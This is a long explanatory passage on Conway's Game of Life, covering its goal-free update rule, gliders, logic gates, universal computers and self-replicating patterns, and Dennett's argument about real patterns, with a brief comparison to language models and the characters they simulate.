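# Conway's Game of Life as a goal-free rule that can run goal-directed patterns

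## What is the Game of Life, and in what sense does its rule have no goal?

The Game of Life, often shortened to Life, is a cellular automaton, a mathematical system in which a fixed rule updates a grid of cells in discrete steps. Life's grid is made of square cells and extends without limit in every direction. Each cell is either on or off, and all the cells update at once. The British mathematician John Horton Conway devised Life, and Martin Gardner introduced it to the public in his October 1970 *Scientific American* column on recreational mathematics. The game has no players. A person chooses which cells are on at the start, and the rule determines everything that follows.

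Life matters outside recreational mathematics because its rule is much simpler than the things it can run. The rule fits in one sentence and has no purpose. Yet some arrangements of cells travel across the grid, some destroy what runs into them and then recover, and some can carry out any computation a digital computer can. Philosophers have used Life to ask whether high-level things such as organisms and purposes are real or only convenient ways of describing something simpler. Researchers in AI safety have used it to define agency and, more recently, to think about language models, which developers train to predict text but which produce characters that appear to have goals. These uses all depend on exactly what the rule is and what it means to call it goal-free.

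### The update rule

A cell's neighbours are the eight cells that touch it along an edge or at a corner. Its next state depends only on whether it is on now and how many of its neighbours are on. Two states and nine possible counts make 18 cases, and the update rule is a table that gives the next state for each.

| Live neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
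| Cell is off now | off | off | off | **on** | off | off | off | off | off |
| Cell is on now | off | off | **on** | **on** | off | off | off | off | off |

Only three of the 18 entries give a live cell. A dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell stays live if it has two or three. Some programmers prefer an equivalent method that counts the live cells in the whole three-by-three block, including the centre. If the total is three, the centre is live in the next step; if it is four, the centre keeps its present state; otherwise the centre is dead.

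Each of the table's 18 entries can be "on" or "off", so Life is one of 2^18, or 262,144, rules of the same form, as Eppstein (2009) points out in *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata*. The usual shorthand for Life's table is B3/S23, which stands for birth on three live neighbours and survival on two or three. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, explains the entries in terms of a population, with deaths from "isolation" and "overpopulation", but these words only make the table easier to remember and add nothing to it.

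A glider, a pattern of five live cells, illustrates the rule. Hash signs mark the live cells. The middle grid gives the number of live neighbours for each position, and the right-hand grid gives the result of applying the rule.

```
now          live neighbours     next
. # . .      1 1 2 1             . . . .
. . # .      3 5 3 2             # . # .
# # # .      1 3 2 2             . # # .
. . . .      2 3 2 1             . # . .
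```

The cell at the top is on and has one live neighbour, so it turns off. So does the cell at the left end of the row of three. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours and stay on. Two off cells have exactly three live neighbours, one at the left of the second row and one in the bottom row, and both turn on. The off cell in the middle of the shape has five and stays off. Outside the window no cell has more than one live neighbour, so nothing happens there. Two cells have gone off and two have come on, which leaves five. Three more rounds of the same counting complete the cycle:

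```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 2 the shape is a shifted mirror image of the original. Geometers call this a glide reflection, and Conway took the name "glider" from it. At step 4 the original shape returns, one cell lower and one cell further right. The arrangement moves even though no single cell stays on through the whole cycle and the table has no entry for motion.

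### The common patterns

A still life is a pattern that the rule leaves unchanged. The simplest is the block, a two-by-two square of live cells. Each of its cells has three live neighbours and stays on, while no cell around it has more than two, so none turns on. An oscillator returns to its starting form after a number of steps called its period. The blinker, a row of three live cells, alternates between horizontal and vertical, so its period is 2. Brown, Karpovich and colleagues (2023), in *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic*, completed a decades-long search by showing that Life has oscillators of every period. A spaceship repeats its form in a new place, and the smallest is the glider.

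Guns and eaters make elaborate constructions possible. A gun is a pattern that stays in place and sends out spaceships at regular intervals. Bill Gosper and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the first one in November 1970. It releases a new glider every 30 steps. Since each glider adds five live cells, the population grows without limit, and the discovery won the group a $50 prize that Conway had offered through Gardner's column. An eater is a pattern that destroys spaceships. The standard one is a still life of seven cells. When a glider arrives on the right path, the collision destroys the glider and disturbs one corner of the eater, which returns to its original form a few steps later.

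Most starting arrangements produce less orderly results. Switching cells on at random sets off a burst of irregular activity that dies down and leaves scattered still lifes and oscillators, which enthusiasts call ash. Eppstein cites experiments by Achim Flammenkamp in which small still lifes and period-2 oscillators made up almost all the objects, while the pulsar, an oscillator of period 3, appeared about once in 20,000 objects and one of period 8 about once in 33 million. Even a tiny starting pattern can take a long time to settle. The R-pentomino, an arrangement of five connected cells, runs for 1,103 steps before it leaves eight blocks, four beehives (a six-cell still life), four blinkers, three other still lifes and six departing gliders.

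Conway's group first saw a glider while following the R-pentomino by hand. Gardner credited the discovery to Conway, but the *Glider* page on LifeWiki, an encyclopedia maintained by Life enthusiasts, credits Richard Guy, a mathematician who was visiting the group in late 1969. Life and its first patterns are usually dated to 1970, the year of Gardner's column.

### What "goal-free" means

To say that the update rule is goal-free is to make four claims about the table, and anyone can check them by reading it.

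No entry in the rule's table describes an arrangement of the grid that the process is to reach or keep. Having three live neighbours makes a cell live at the next step, but three is only a condition, not a target. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) describes a significant agent as one that takes measurements, compares them with a setpoint and tries to reduce the error. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is colder than its setpoint. In Life, a live cell with one live neighbour turns off, and no entry in the table acts to bring its count up to two.

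Applying the rule also involves no comparison of outcomes, because each case has exactly one result. Life differs in this way from chess and Go, where players make choices. Gardner reports a remark by Arthur Burks, a pioneer of the field, that these games can also count as complicated cellular automata, except that their players choose among possible next states in order to reach a winning one.

The next state of the grid also depends only on the present state, not on any later one. The R-pentomino leaves eight blocks after 1,103 steps, but that outcome has no influence on any of those steps.

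Finally, the rule applies to every pattern in the same way. The table uses only a cell's state and its count of live neighbours, so it makes no difference whether the cell belongs to a glider, a computer or a piece of debris. If the single cell at the top of the glider at step 0 above is switched off, the four remaining cells turn into a beehive within three steps and stay that way permanently. Nothing in the rule restores the glider. Bostrom (2011), in *The Game of Life*, notes that Life's structures are fragile in general, and that changing one cell will often make them dissolve. An eater does recover from a collision, under the same 18 entries. Its ability to recover therefore comes from the arrangement of its cells, and one could not find it by reading the table.

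One objection is that Life's rule might have ash as its goal. Random starts tend to end in ash. LifeWiki's *Soup* page reports that when between a quarter and a half of the cells are on at the start, about 2.9 per cent are on at the end. Some writers define goals by this kind of convergence. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* starts from the cybernetician Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, and treats a direction as a goal if the system moves that way under a variety of circumstances.

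It seems better not to call this convergence a goal. It depends on the starting pattern, since typical starts settle but a glider gun on an otherwise empty grid never does under the same rule. (In 2009, Eppstein listed as unproven the claim that every cell in a random universe eventually settles into a repeating cycle.) A stray glider that hits a field of ash will also usually leave a different field of ash, and nothing works to bring back the old one. Convergence is also not enough under the same paper's criteria, which require that the direction at least appear to come from the system itself, unlike that of a leaf in the wind.

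### Conway's aim and the rule

Conway did have goals when he designed the rule. Gardner lists three: no starting pattern should have a simple proof that it grows forever, some patterns should nevertheless appear to do so, and some simple ones should change for a long time before they die out, freeze or begin to repeat. Conway told Thomas (2002), in *Games, Life and the Game of Life*, that his larger aim was to find a "spectacularly simple" system that could carry out arbitrary computations. John von Neumann had built a system that could do this in the 1950s, but it had 29 states per cell because he added states whenever he wanted a new ability. Conway's group instead spent two years of tea and coffee breaks adjusting the conditions for birth and death until populations neither exploded nor died off too readily, and then set about learning what the resulting rule could do.

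Conway's purpose in choosing the rule is not part of the table. If someone had filled in the 18 entries by tossing a coin and happened to arrive at B3/S23, every glider would move just as it does now. His purpose explains why people study this rule rather than one of the other 262,143, but not why a given cell turns on. The same is true of von Neumann's much longer table, even though he put each ability in on purpose. This distinction will matter later because language models also have designers with aims, and whether those aims, or any others, are present in the models is a separate question.

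### A working definition of a goal-directed pattern

Whether a pattern can have a goal when the rule has none depends on how goal-directedness is defined. As a rough definition, a pattern is goal-directed to the extent that it brings about or maintains a particular outcome across many different surroundings by responding differently to different disturbances. This follows Levin and Resnik, who require persistence and plasticity of even the most basic goal-seeking. The definition does not require the pattern to be conscious or the future to act on the past. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, argues that goals are compatible with ordinary causal mechanisms, which are the only kind in Life.

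The definition needs its second half because different starts can lead to the same outcome without that outcome being a goal. Three of the five ways to join four cells edge to edge turn into a beehive within three steps, but nobody would say that those cells were trying to become one. A ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl raises the same difficulty. Heylighen deals with it by restricting goals to systems far from equilibrium, meaning roughly those that need a flow of energy to keep going. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of moving patterns in Lenia, a continuous relative of Life, objects that the restriction excludes Lenia altogether because Lenia has no obvious energy variable. Life has none either, so the restriction would rule out goals in Life by definition, whatever its patterns did.

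A glider fits the working definition poorly, because it keeps its course only while its path is empty and doesn't adjust when something is in the way. An eater fits somewhat better, since it restores itself after several kinds of collision, though the range is small. Judging either pattern also depends a good deal on where the observer draws its boundary. Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that the same physical system may or may not show goal-directed behaviour, depending on what the observer marks off as the agent. The observer has a lot of freedom in making that choice on a Life grid, where only on and off cells separate a pattern from its surroundings.

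### Text predictors and their characters

The comparison with language models needs a few terms. A next-token predictor is a model that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model so that it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge collection of documents. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. In sampling, a program produces new text by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again on the longer text. Since many documents contain people who want things, predicting the text well requires some model of what those people want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026)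 gives the example of a story in which a man must decide whether to recommend an ex-colleague for a job he wants himself. A plausible continuation has to take account of the man's ambitions. He is a simulated character, or simulacrum, and on this view the model that continues the text is the simulator. Post-training, the next stage, may include further training on selected conversations and reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that score well, for instance with human raters. Post-training shapes one character in particular, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. A response can score well without being the most likely continuation of any text, so from this stage on the developers are no longer training for prediction alone.

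One might compare the model to the update rule and the character to the glider. Whether that comparison is legitimate depends on which inferences hold in Life, where every part can be inspected. We need to ask whether a rule's lack of goals lets us conclude anything about the goals of the patterns it runs, and whether a pattern's pursuit of a goal lets us conclude anything about the rule.

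## How can a pattern in Life compute and copy itself?

Those questions matter mainly because people have built working computers out of gliders and eaters and, later, machines that assemble copies of themselves. All of these machines run on the 18 entries of the update rule. The copying machines depend on the same glider collisions as the computers, so this section starts with how a collision can do logic.

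### Gliders as bits

Gosper's gun sends out one glider every 30 steps along a fixed diagonal. A designer can treat each 30-step slot in that stream as one bit, with a glider standing for 1 and a gap for 0, so the stream works as a wire. A gun by itself produces only 1s, so the designer writes data by using other gliders to remove some from the stream. When two gliders meet at right angles with the right spacing, both vanish and leave nothing behind, in as few as four steps.

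Durand and Róka (1998), in *The Game of Life: Universality Revisited*, build their logic gates mainly from a collision in which two gliders destroy each other. In a NOT gate, a gun's stream of gliders crosses the path of an input A. If A holds a glider, it collides with the gun's glider and both disappear, so the output is 0. If A is empty, the gun's glider carries on and the output is 1.

An AND gate has two inputs, A and B. The gun's stream crosses A's path and then B's, and the output is whatever continues along B's path. An eater sits at the end of the gun's line. The four possible inputs give the following results.

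| A | B | Where the gun's stream crosses A | Where it crosses B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the gun's glider passes | the gun's glider passes and the eater destroys it | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | the gun's glider passes | the gun's glider and B's glider destroy each other | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | A's glider and the gun's glider destroy each other | nothing arrives | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | A's glider and the gun's glider destroy each other | B's glider passes | 1 |

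Without the eater, the spare glider in the first row would fly on and might hit another part of the machine. NOT and AND are enough to build any logic circuit. For example, "A or B" is the same as "not (not A and not B)".

Making the gates is easier than routing and timing the signals between them. A NOT gate turns its signal through a right angle, and two full streams from Gosper guns cannot cross without collisions. Conway thinned the streams with a different collision, the kickback, in which one glider vanishes and the other reverses direction. A glider kicked back and forth between two streams removes some of the gliders from each, and thinned streams can pass through each other's gaps. Signals also have to arrive on exactly the right step, since a glider that arrives one step late produces a different collision.

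In the mid-1980s, David Buckingham and Mark Niemiec used such parts to build a machine that adds two binary numbers. It takes one bit from each number every 60 steps, starting with the lowest digit. In one demonstration, the inputs are 0111 and 1100, which are 14 and 3 when read lowest digit first, and after 900 steps the output is 10001, or 17.

### Conway's proof

A circuit of gates has a fixed amount of memory, but a universal computer needs memory that can grow during a calculation. The usual model is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and symbol read, the table gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. Computer scientists generally accept that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that follows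 a definite procedure. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine from a description written on its tape.

Conway published his proof that Life contains a universal computer in 1982, in *Winning Ways for Your Mathematical Plays*, written with Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy. The proof uses a counter machine, which has a few counters that each hold a whole number of any size. Its program can add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter (or jump to another line if the counter is at zero), and halt. *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life* (Rendell, 2014) explains the counter machine in detail.

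A few counters can replace a tape. Suppose the tape uses only the symbols 0 and 1. Read outwards from the head, the symbols on its right form a binary number with the lowest digit first, and those on its left form another. If the right side reads 1, 0, 1 followed only by zeros, its number is 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. To move the head one place to the right, the machine halves 5, which gives 2 with a remainder of 1. The remainder is the symbol now under the head, and 2 is the number for the remaining 0, 1. The machine also doubles the left-hand number and adds the symbol the head has just written. It can halve and double by repeatedly adding and subtracting one.

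Life has room for such counters because its grid is infinite. In Conway's design, a block's distance from a base represents the number. One group of gliders pushes the block further away, another pulls it back, and the machine can detect when the block has reached the base. Conway's method needed 30 gliders to add one. In 1990 Dean Hickerson built a working version that pushes the block with three gliders and pulls it back with two.

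Durand and Róka believe that Conway's proof contains an error. Guns never stop firing, so a circuit keeps producing outputs, most of them meaningless, and a meaningless output could move a block that should stay still. Slower guns would prevent this if each signal had time to cross the whole circuit before the next one started. But in Conway's construction, slower guns are larger, which makes the circuit larger and the crossing longer. Durand and Róka suggest several ways around the problem. One is to build a single small universal machine and look up guns that are slow enough for it. Another is to avoid counters by proving that Life can imitate every other two-dimensional cellular automaton, including ones already known to be universal.

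Life can therefore simulate itself. Wolfram's *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century* shows a pattern from the 1990s, 499 cells on a side, that behaves as a single cell of Life. A large enough array of these patterns runs a game of Life.

### Computers that have run

The doubt about Conway's proof no longer matters much, because people have since built the machines. In 2002 Paul Chapman completed a universal counter machine with 12 counters and 87 instructions. It stores lists of numbers in single counters as powers of primes, which makes it extremely slow.

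Paul Rendell had finished a Turing machine in Life two years earlier. Rendell's shorter paper, *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life*, describes the machine's table as a three-by-three array of memory cells, one for each pairing of three internal states with three symbols. Each memory cell is a loop with room for eight circulating gliders, and the pattern of gliders and gaps encodes what the machine does next. To look up an entry, the machine sends one spaceship along the row for its present state and another along the column for the symbol it has read. The spaceships collide at the memory cell where the row and column meet, and the collision opens a gate that lets out a copy of the loop's contents.

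The tape consists of two stacks, one for each side of the head. Each compartment in a stack can trap three gliders, which bounce back and forth between two glider streams. When the head moves, the machine adds a symbol to one stack and removes one from the other, so the tape in effect slides past the machine. This first version had a short tape and could only double the length of a string of symbols. A slightly cut-down version takes 10,560 steps of Life for each cycle of the Turing machine.

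In 2010 Rendell enlarged the table to 13 states and eight symbols, enough for a universal machine. Its tape was finite until 2011, when he added convoys of moving patterns that fire gliders at the ends of the stacks, building new compartments there faster than the machine can fill them.

| Machine | Starting size in cells | Life steps per machine cycle | Sample task | Steps for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
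| Chapman's counter machine (2002) | 3,800 × 18,860 | about 20,800 | adding 1 and 1 | 32.5 million |
| Rendell's universal machine (2010) | 12,690 × 12,652 | 18,960 | doubling a string of three symbols | 116 million |
| Rendell's machine with a growing tape (2011) | about 100,000 × 100,000 | 23,040 | doubling a string of three symbols | 141 million |

Golly, a free program for running cellular automata, saves the results for recurring arrangements and reuses them, so Rendell's laptop finished the 116 million steps in under two minutes. The machine with the growing tape starts with 692,000 live cells and has about 971 million by the time it finishes doubling the string, because the convoys keep building whether or not the machine needs the space.

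More recent machines look like ordinary computers. LifeWiki's *Universal computer* page lists an 8-bit programmable computer that Nicolas Loizeau made in 2016 from four basic parts. It also lists the 323, a 32-bit processor that an enthusiast using the name "blah" released in December 2024. The 323 has 15 registers and keeps its program and data in the same memory.

Universality also limits what anyone can predict about Life. Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Since a pattern in Life can run any program, no procedure can tell what every pattern will eventually do either. Even someone who knows the update rule may have no better method than to run the pattern and wait.

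### Building by collision

Gliders can also build things, because some collisions leave behind a block or an eater. Three well-placed gliders make an oscillator of period 15, and eight make a Gosper gun. A long enough series of gliders can make a very large machine, if someone can work out the right series.

The most convenient method is the slow salvo, a line of gliders travelling in the same direction towards a target such as a block. Each glider changes the target into some other small stable object, and the next arrives only after that object has settled, so the gaps between gliders can be arbitrarily long. *New Wrinkles in the Slow-Salvo Construction Game* (2014), a running list of construction projects, notes that slow salvos are universal, meaning they can make anything that gliders arriving from all directions can make.

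Durand and Róka give a short proof that some patterns in Life, which enthusiasts call Gardens of Eden, have no predecessor. Such a pattern can exist only at the first step, so no machine can build one. A universal constructor in Life can build the very broad class of glider-constructible patterns.

A constructor needs a way to turn a coded tape into a salvo of gliders. One design of the 2010s did this with a long row of blocks and only two commands. The first command pulled the next block closer, and the second destroyed that block, sending a glider at right angles towards the building site. The block's position determined the glider's path, so a string of the two commands was effectively a list of gliders to fire. In 2015 Simon Ekström showed that a single line of gliders, at least 90 steps apart, can control a universal construction arm through the gaps between them.

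If the tape of a self-copying machine had to describe the whole machine, including the tape, the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this problem in the 1940s by having the machine use the tape twice. The machine first follows the tape as instructions to build a new body. It then copies the tape symbol by symbol, without interpreting it, and attaches the copy to the new body.

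The early constructors in Life never came close to copying themselves. Chapman's 2004 prototype had no mechanism for copying its instructions, so it could not have replicated even with the right program. It built one eater, and with a small change it built a line of them. Nobody wrote another program for it, apparently because it was too hard to program. In 2009 Adam Goucher, a mathematician, combined it with a computer in a pattern of 482,000 live cells, but that machine never built even a row of eaters.

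### Patterns that copy themselves

Andrew Wade announced the first pattern to build a complete copy of itself in May 2010. His pattern, Gemini, has a construction unit at each end of a long tape of gliders, which travel back and forth between the two. As the gliders arrive, each unit builds a replacement for itself a little further on, and the machine also destroys the old units. Gemini does not need to copy its tape, because the new units reflect the same gliders that directed their construction. Enthusiasts class it as a spaceship because it moves across the grid without multiplying. The two ends are about 4.2 million cells apart along the diagonal, and a glider moves one cell every four steps, so a full cycle takes about 34 million steps.

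In *The Recursive Universe* (1985), William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine would occupy about 10^13 cells, a square more than three million cells on a side. The square that encloses Gemini contains nearly 1.8 × 10^13 cells. That is surprisingly close, but the comparison makes the estimate look more accurate than it was, because Gemini's square is almost entirely empty, with fewer than a million live cells, and its size comes from the length of the tape. Goucher's 2009 computer-constructor fits into 84,600 by 73,400 cells, about 1/1,600 of Poundstone's estimate, but it never copied itself.

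Dave Greene completed the first true replicator in Life in November 2013. It copies its tape as well as its machinery, and the parent stays in place. Each copy makes one more, so the copies form a lengthening line.

In 2018 Goucher finished a more ambitious replicator, the 0E0P metacell. A metacell is a large pattern that acts as one cell of a cellular automaton. In an older design, the 499-cell square that Wolfram shows, even an "off" metacell contains all the machinery. The name 0E0P means that state 0 is encoded by zero population, so an "off" metacell is empty space. Whenever an empty site might have to turn on, its neighbours must build a whole metacell there.

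*Shrinking The 0E0P Metacell*, a forum discussion that Anivec (2024) opened, describes how a metacell copies itself and computes its next state. A metacell sends its building instructions to the neighbouring sites one after another in a fixed order. If a site already has a metacell, something there absorbs the gliders carrying the instructions, so two parents never build in the same place. All the new metacells start their next cycle on the same step. Each one then looks up its next state in a table of 4,096 entries, which the designer can fill in to imitate different rules, and those that should be off destroy themselves. One cycle lasts about 2^36 steps, or 69 billion. For roughly seven-eighths of that time the metacells only wait, so that the arrangement looks like the pattern it is imitating.

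Golly, a program for running Life patterns, cannot run the 0E0P metacell through a full cycle in a reasonable time. The claim that the metacell copies itself therefore rests on its design and on knowledge of how its parts behave. In a deterministic system this is good evidence, but it is weaker than a complete run. Pavel Grankovskiy has since built a much simpler replicator whose copies also spread in two dimensions, and Golly has run it through several cycles.

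Self-construction in Life does not require recently discovered parts. The 0E0P metacell contains long chains of the Snark, a glider reflector discovered in 2013, but in 2019 Michael Simkin assembled a self-constructing pattern using modern building methods and only the kinds of parts that enthusiasts already had in the 1970s. The first enthusiasts did not know how to arrange those parts, and their computers were too slow to search for a way.

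### Anything constructible from 15 gliders

Since November 2022, enthusiasts have had a method for building any glider-constructible pattern, however large or complicated, from the same small number of gliders. The number was 16 at first and soon fell to 15. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains the method, which stores the instructions in the distance between the gliders at the start.

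The machine reads the distance by repeatedly halving it. Suppose a large moving pattern is D cells away and approaches at one cell every 12 steps. The machine sends a glider toward it at one cell every four steps. The gap closes at 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 of a cell per step, so they meet after 3D steps, when the pattern is still 3D/4 cells away. The return signal takes another 3D steps, during which the pattern comes another D/4 cells closer. The remaining distance is D/2, so the next round trip takes half as long.

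Each trip also reveals one bit. The signal comes back as either a glider or a gap in a stream of gliders, depending on whether the distance was odd or even in suitable units. If the distance starts at 13 units, for example, repeatedly halving it and rounding down gives 6, 3 and 1, and the machine reads 1, 0, 1, 1. A long enough starting distance can encode any finite list of instructions. The 15 gliders first collide to make four moving patterns, whose interactions read the bits and carry out the construction.

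Most of the instructions are for preparation and cleanup, not for building the desired pattern. To build a device that counts in decimal, the method uses 1,665,791 bits. More than a million of them build a better construction arm, 133,900 clear away debris, and only 58,173 build the counter itself. The starting distance that encodes all these bits, measured in cells, is a number with more than 500,000 digits, which no existing simulator can handle. The demonstration that has been run gets 28 bits from the distance and the rest from extra streams of spaceships. Wolfram still describes the 15-glider result as a conjecture, which seems too cautious, because the method is explicit and the demonstration has tested the building and cleanup. However, nobody has seen 15 gliders complete the whole process unaided.

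### Smaller machines under other rules

Much smaller self-copying patterns exist under rules similar to Life's. HighLife differs from Life only in that an off cell with six live neighbours also turns on. It has a small pattern that turns into two copies of itself every 12 steps. Under another rule of the same form, B1357/S1357, every pattern produces copies of itself, so self-copying is not always a sign of complex machinery.

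The smallest recent machine takes this much further. *Zero-Cell/Zero-Residue*, from November 2025, presents a universal constructor that copies itself in 27 steps with a tape of 12 cells. The previous record it cites, from 2018, had 12,877 cells. Neither machine runs in Life. The older one uses a rule with 32 states, and the new one uses a specially written rule with 15. The new rule's table has entries for extending a construction arm, depositing a cell and pulling the arm back. By the paper's measure, this rule is hundreds of times more complex than the old one. Like von Neumann, its designer built these abilities into the table instead of the pattern. Life's table has no such entries, so a machine in Life must get all of its abilities from the arrangement of its cells.

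Progress within Life itself has been steadier. By 2017 a self-constructing spaceship called the Demonoid needed 19 still lifes for each of its construction arms, down from 48 in an earlier version. In February 2025 somebody found a way to make a confined R-pentomino repeat every 80 steps, and the most compact spaceship gun so far, which uses that discovery, appeared the same day. Nobody in the discussion of the 0E0P metacell had reported a finished smaller version by its latest post, in December 2025.

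### Design, chance and learning

These machines show that some arrangements of cells can compute or copy themselves under Life's rule, but they provide very little evidence about how often such arrangements would arise without a designer. Wolfram points out that the computers built in Life in the 1990s were modeled on kinds of machine whose purpose people already understood. Even when a computer search finds a new part, a person has usually decided what the search should look for.

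Chance might eventually produce a self-copying pattern. *Winning Ways* argues that one must appear somewhere if a random grid is large enough. In the early 1990s Rich Schroeppel described how this might happen on an infinite grid that starts almost empty. Most of what survives the first few steps is blocks and blinkers, and a rare glider that hits one can set off a chain of collisions that releases more gliders. He conjectured that one of these chains would eventually produce a salvo of gliders that builds a copy of its own source. No one has seen this happen. The existing self-copying patterns all start on an otherwise empty grid, and a single stray glider could wreck them.

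Nobody has built a pattern in Life that learns, either. Neither LifeWiki's list of computers nor the construction projects in *New Wrinkles in the Slow-Salvo Construction Game* include one. A universal computer in Life could run a learning program, just as it could run a program that plays chess. But it would be slow, since a billion cycles of Rendell's universal machine would take about 19 trillion steps of Life.

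A program that learns from data on its own tape would still have no contact with the rest of the grid. To be an agent there, it would also need to detect and change the objects around it. Construction arms can already change objects. The counters can detect them in a limited way, since they can check whether a block has reached its base, but only because the designer knew in advance where the block would be.

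## Are gliders and chess players in Life real, or only convenient descriptions?

Rendell's universal machine has a tape, a head and a table of instructions, yet the update rule covers only single cells and their neighbours. Someone patient enough could predict everything the machine does by applying that rule, without mentioning a tape. The tape may therefore be only a convenient description for people who cannot keep track of 160 million cells. The same doubt applies to minds. People predict one another's behaviour by talking about beliefs and desires, but anyone who looks inside a brain finds only biological cells.

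The philosopher Daniel Dennett used Life to defend a position between fully accepting such patterns as real and rejecting them. Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that beliefs resemble centres of gravity. A body's centre of gravity is a mathematical point with no matter of its own, but calculations that use it give the right answers. Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he has ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. He suggests taking an abstract object seriously when it helps people describe and predict the world, and he offers a test.

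### The compression test

Dennett begins with six pictures, which he calls frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which gives five black bars. It also added random errors, few in some frames and many in others. Nobody can see the bars in the frame with the most errors.

Suppose someone wants to send a frame to a friend. Listing every dot as black or white takes 900 bits and works for any frame. A message such as "five bars, except for these dots" may be shorter. Dennett takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin the idea that a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. A frame therefore contains a real pattern if some description of it takes fewer than 900 bits.

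How many bits the bars save depends on the number of errors. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so a frame with nine wrong dots needs about 90 bits for the errors and a few more for the bars. Two of Dennett's frames have 25 per cent noise. Listing 225 wrong dots one at a time would take more than 2,000 bits, while sending the frame itself takes only 900. The best code for that many errors takes about 730 bits, so the bars still save some bits, but they save none once half the dots are wrong at random.

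Whether a shorter description exists does not depend on whether anyone has thought of it. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, compares three descriptions of the string 0110111001101110. He scores each by adding the length of the repeated unit to the number of digits it gets wrong. Repeating 01 scores 2 + 10 = 12, repeating 01101111 scores 8 + 2 = 10, and writing out the whole string scores 16, so he picks 01101111 as the best of the three. But the string is 01101110 written twice, so repeating that unit makes no errors and scores 8, which is lower than any of the descriptions he compares.

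Observers have some choice in which pattern to use. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones relies on a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and expects to lose only 5 per cent of his bets, but his pattern takes much longer to work out. Suppose they bet a dollar at a time at even odds and Jones wins three times out of four. Jones then gains an average of 50 cents a bet and Brown gains 90. If Jones can place two bets in the time Brown takes to calculate one, Jones makes more money. If Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance, Jones can point to his winnings. Dennett accepts both patterns as real and leaves the choice between them to the person who has to bear the errors and do the calculation.

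### From cells to chess

Dennett applies the test to Life using his three stances, which are ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out the result from physical laws. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will do what it is designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we ask what the thing believes and wants, then expect it to act accordingly.

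| What the observer describes | How the observer predicts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cells (physical stance) | applies the update rule to every cell | nothing, apart from slips in the calculation |
| Gliders and eaters (design stance) | uses laws such as "one diagonal cell every four steps" | something gets in the way |
| A Turing machine (design stance) | reads the symbol and looks up the machine's next state | debris breaks the machine |
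| A chess player (intentional stance) | works out which move a good player would make | debris breaks the machine, or the program plays badly |

Nothing moves at the level of cells, because each cell is a fixed place that turns on and off. Motion appears only when an observer treats five live cells now and five live cells four steps later as the same glider. Prediction then becomes much easier. Using the update rule to find a glider after 4,000 steps means checking about 25 cells at each step, or 100,000 in all. An observer who knows about gliders can divide 4,000 by four and move the shape 1,000 cells along its diagonal. But laws about gliders and eaters hold only, in Dennett's phrase, "provided nothing encroaches".

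The starting grid and the update rule together determine every later grid, so they are a complete and fairly short description of the whole history, however long it runs. Talking about gliders can shorten the description of the starting grid, but it mainly saves the observer from having to run the rule, a benefit the 900-dot test does not quite capture.

To see a Turing machine on the grid, an observer must also decide which groups of gliders count as which symbols. The observer can then predict the result of each cycle with one lookup in the machine's table, instead of computing thousands of steps of Life.

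A universal computer can run any chess program, so Dennett imagines one on the Life grid that plays chess against itself. An observer who knows which streams of gliders stand for which moves can predict the game without following the program. If one side has left its queen where a rook can safely take it, the observer predicts that the rook will take the queen, and so that the machine will emit a particular stream of gliders. The observer has then predicted the states of individual cells without calculating any of them. Dennett had made the same point about ordinary computers in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he called predicting a chess computer's moves from its physics possible in principle but "pointless and herculean".

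In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares finding White's best move with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. That number of steps is almost certainly far too low, since Rendell's machine needs many more for even a trivial task. Predicting the move from the intentional stance avoids the calculation but loses a good deal of precision. Dennett estimates that the stance usually rules out only about nine-tenths of the legal moves, which leaves around three in a position with 30. A weak program will sometimes choose a move outside those three.

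### Four other views of the chess player

Dennett compares his view of beliefs with those of four other philosophers. He does not apply their views to the chess player, but one can work out roughly what each would say about it.

Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. He would want to inspect a machine before saying it had beliefs. A typical chess program stores the position of every piece, so Fodor would probably agree that it represents the board. He would be less likely to accept an observer's claim that the player "likes to bring its queen out early" if that tendency came from many small features of the program and nothing in memory corresponded to it.

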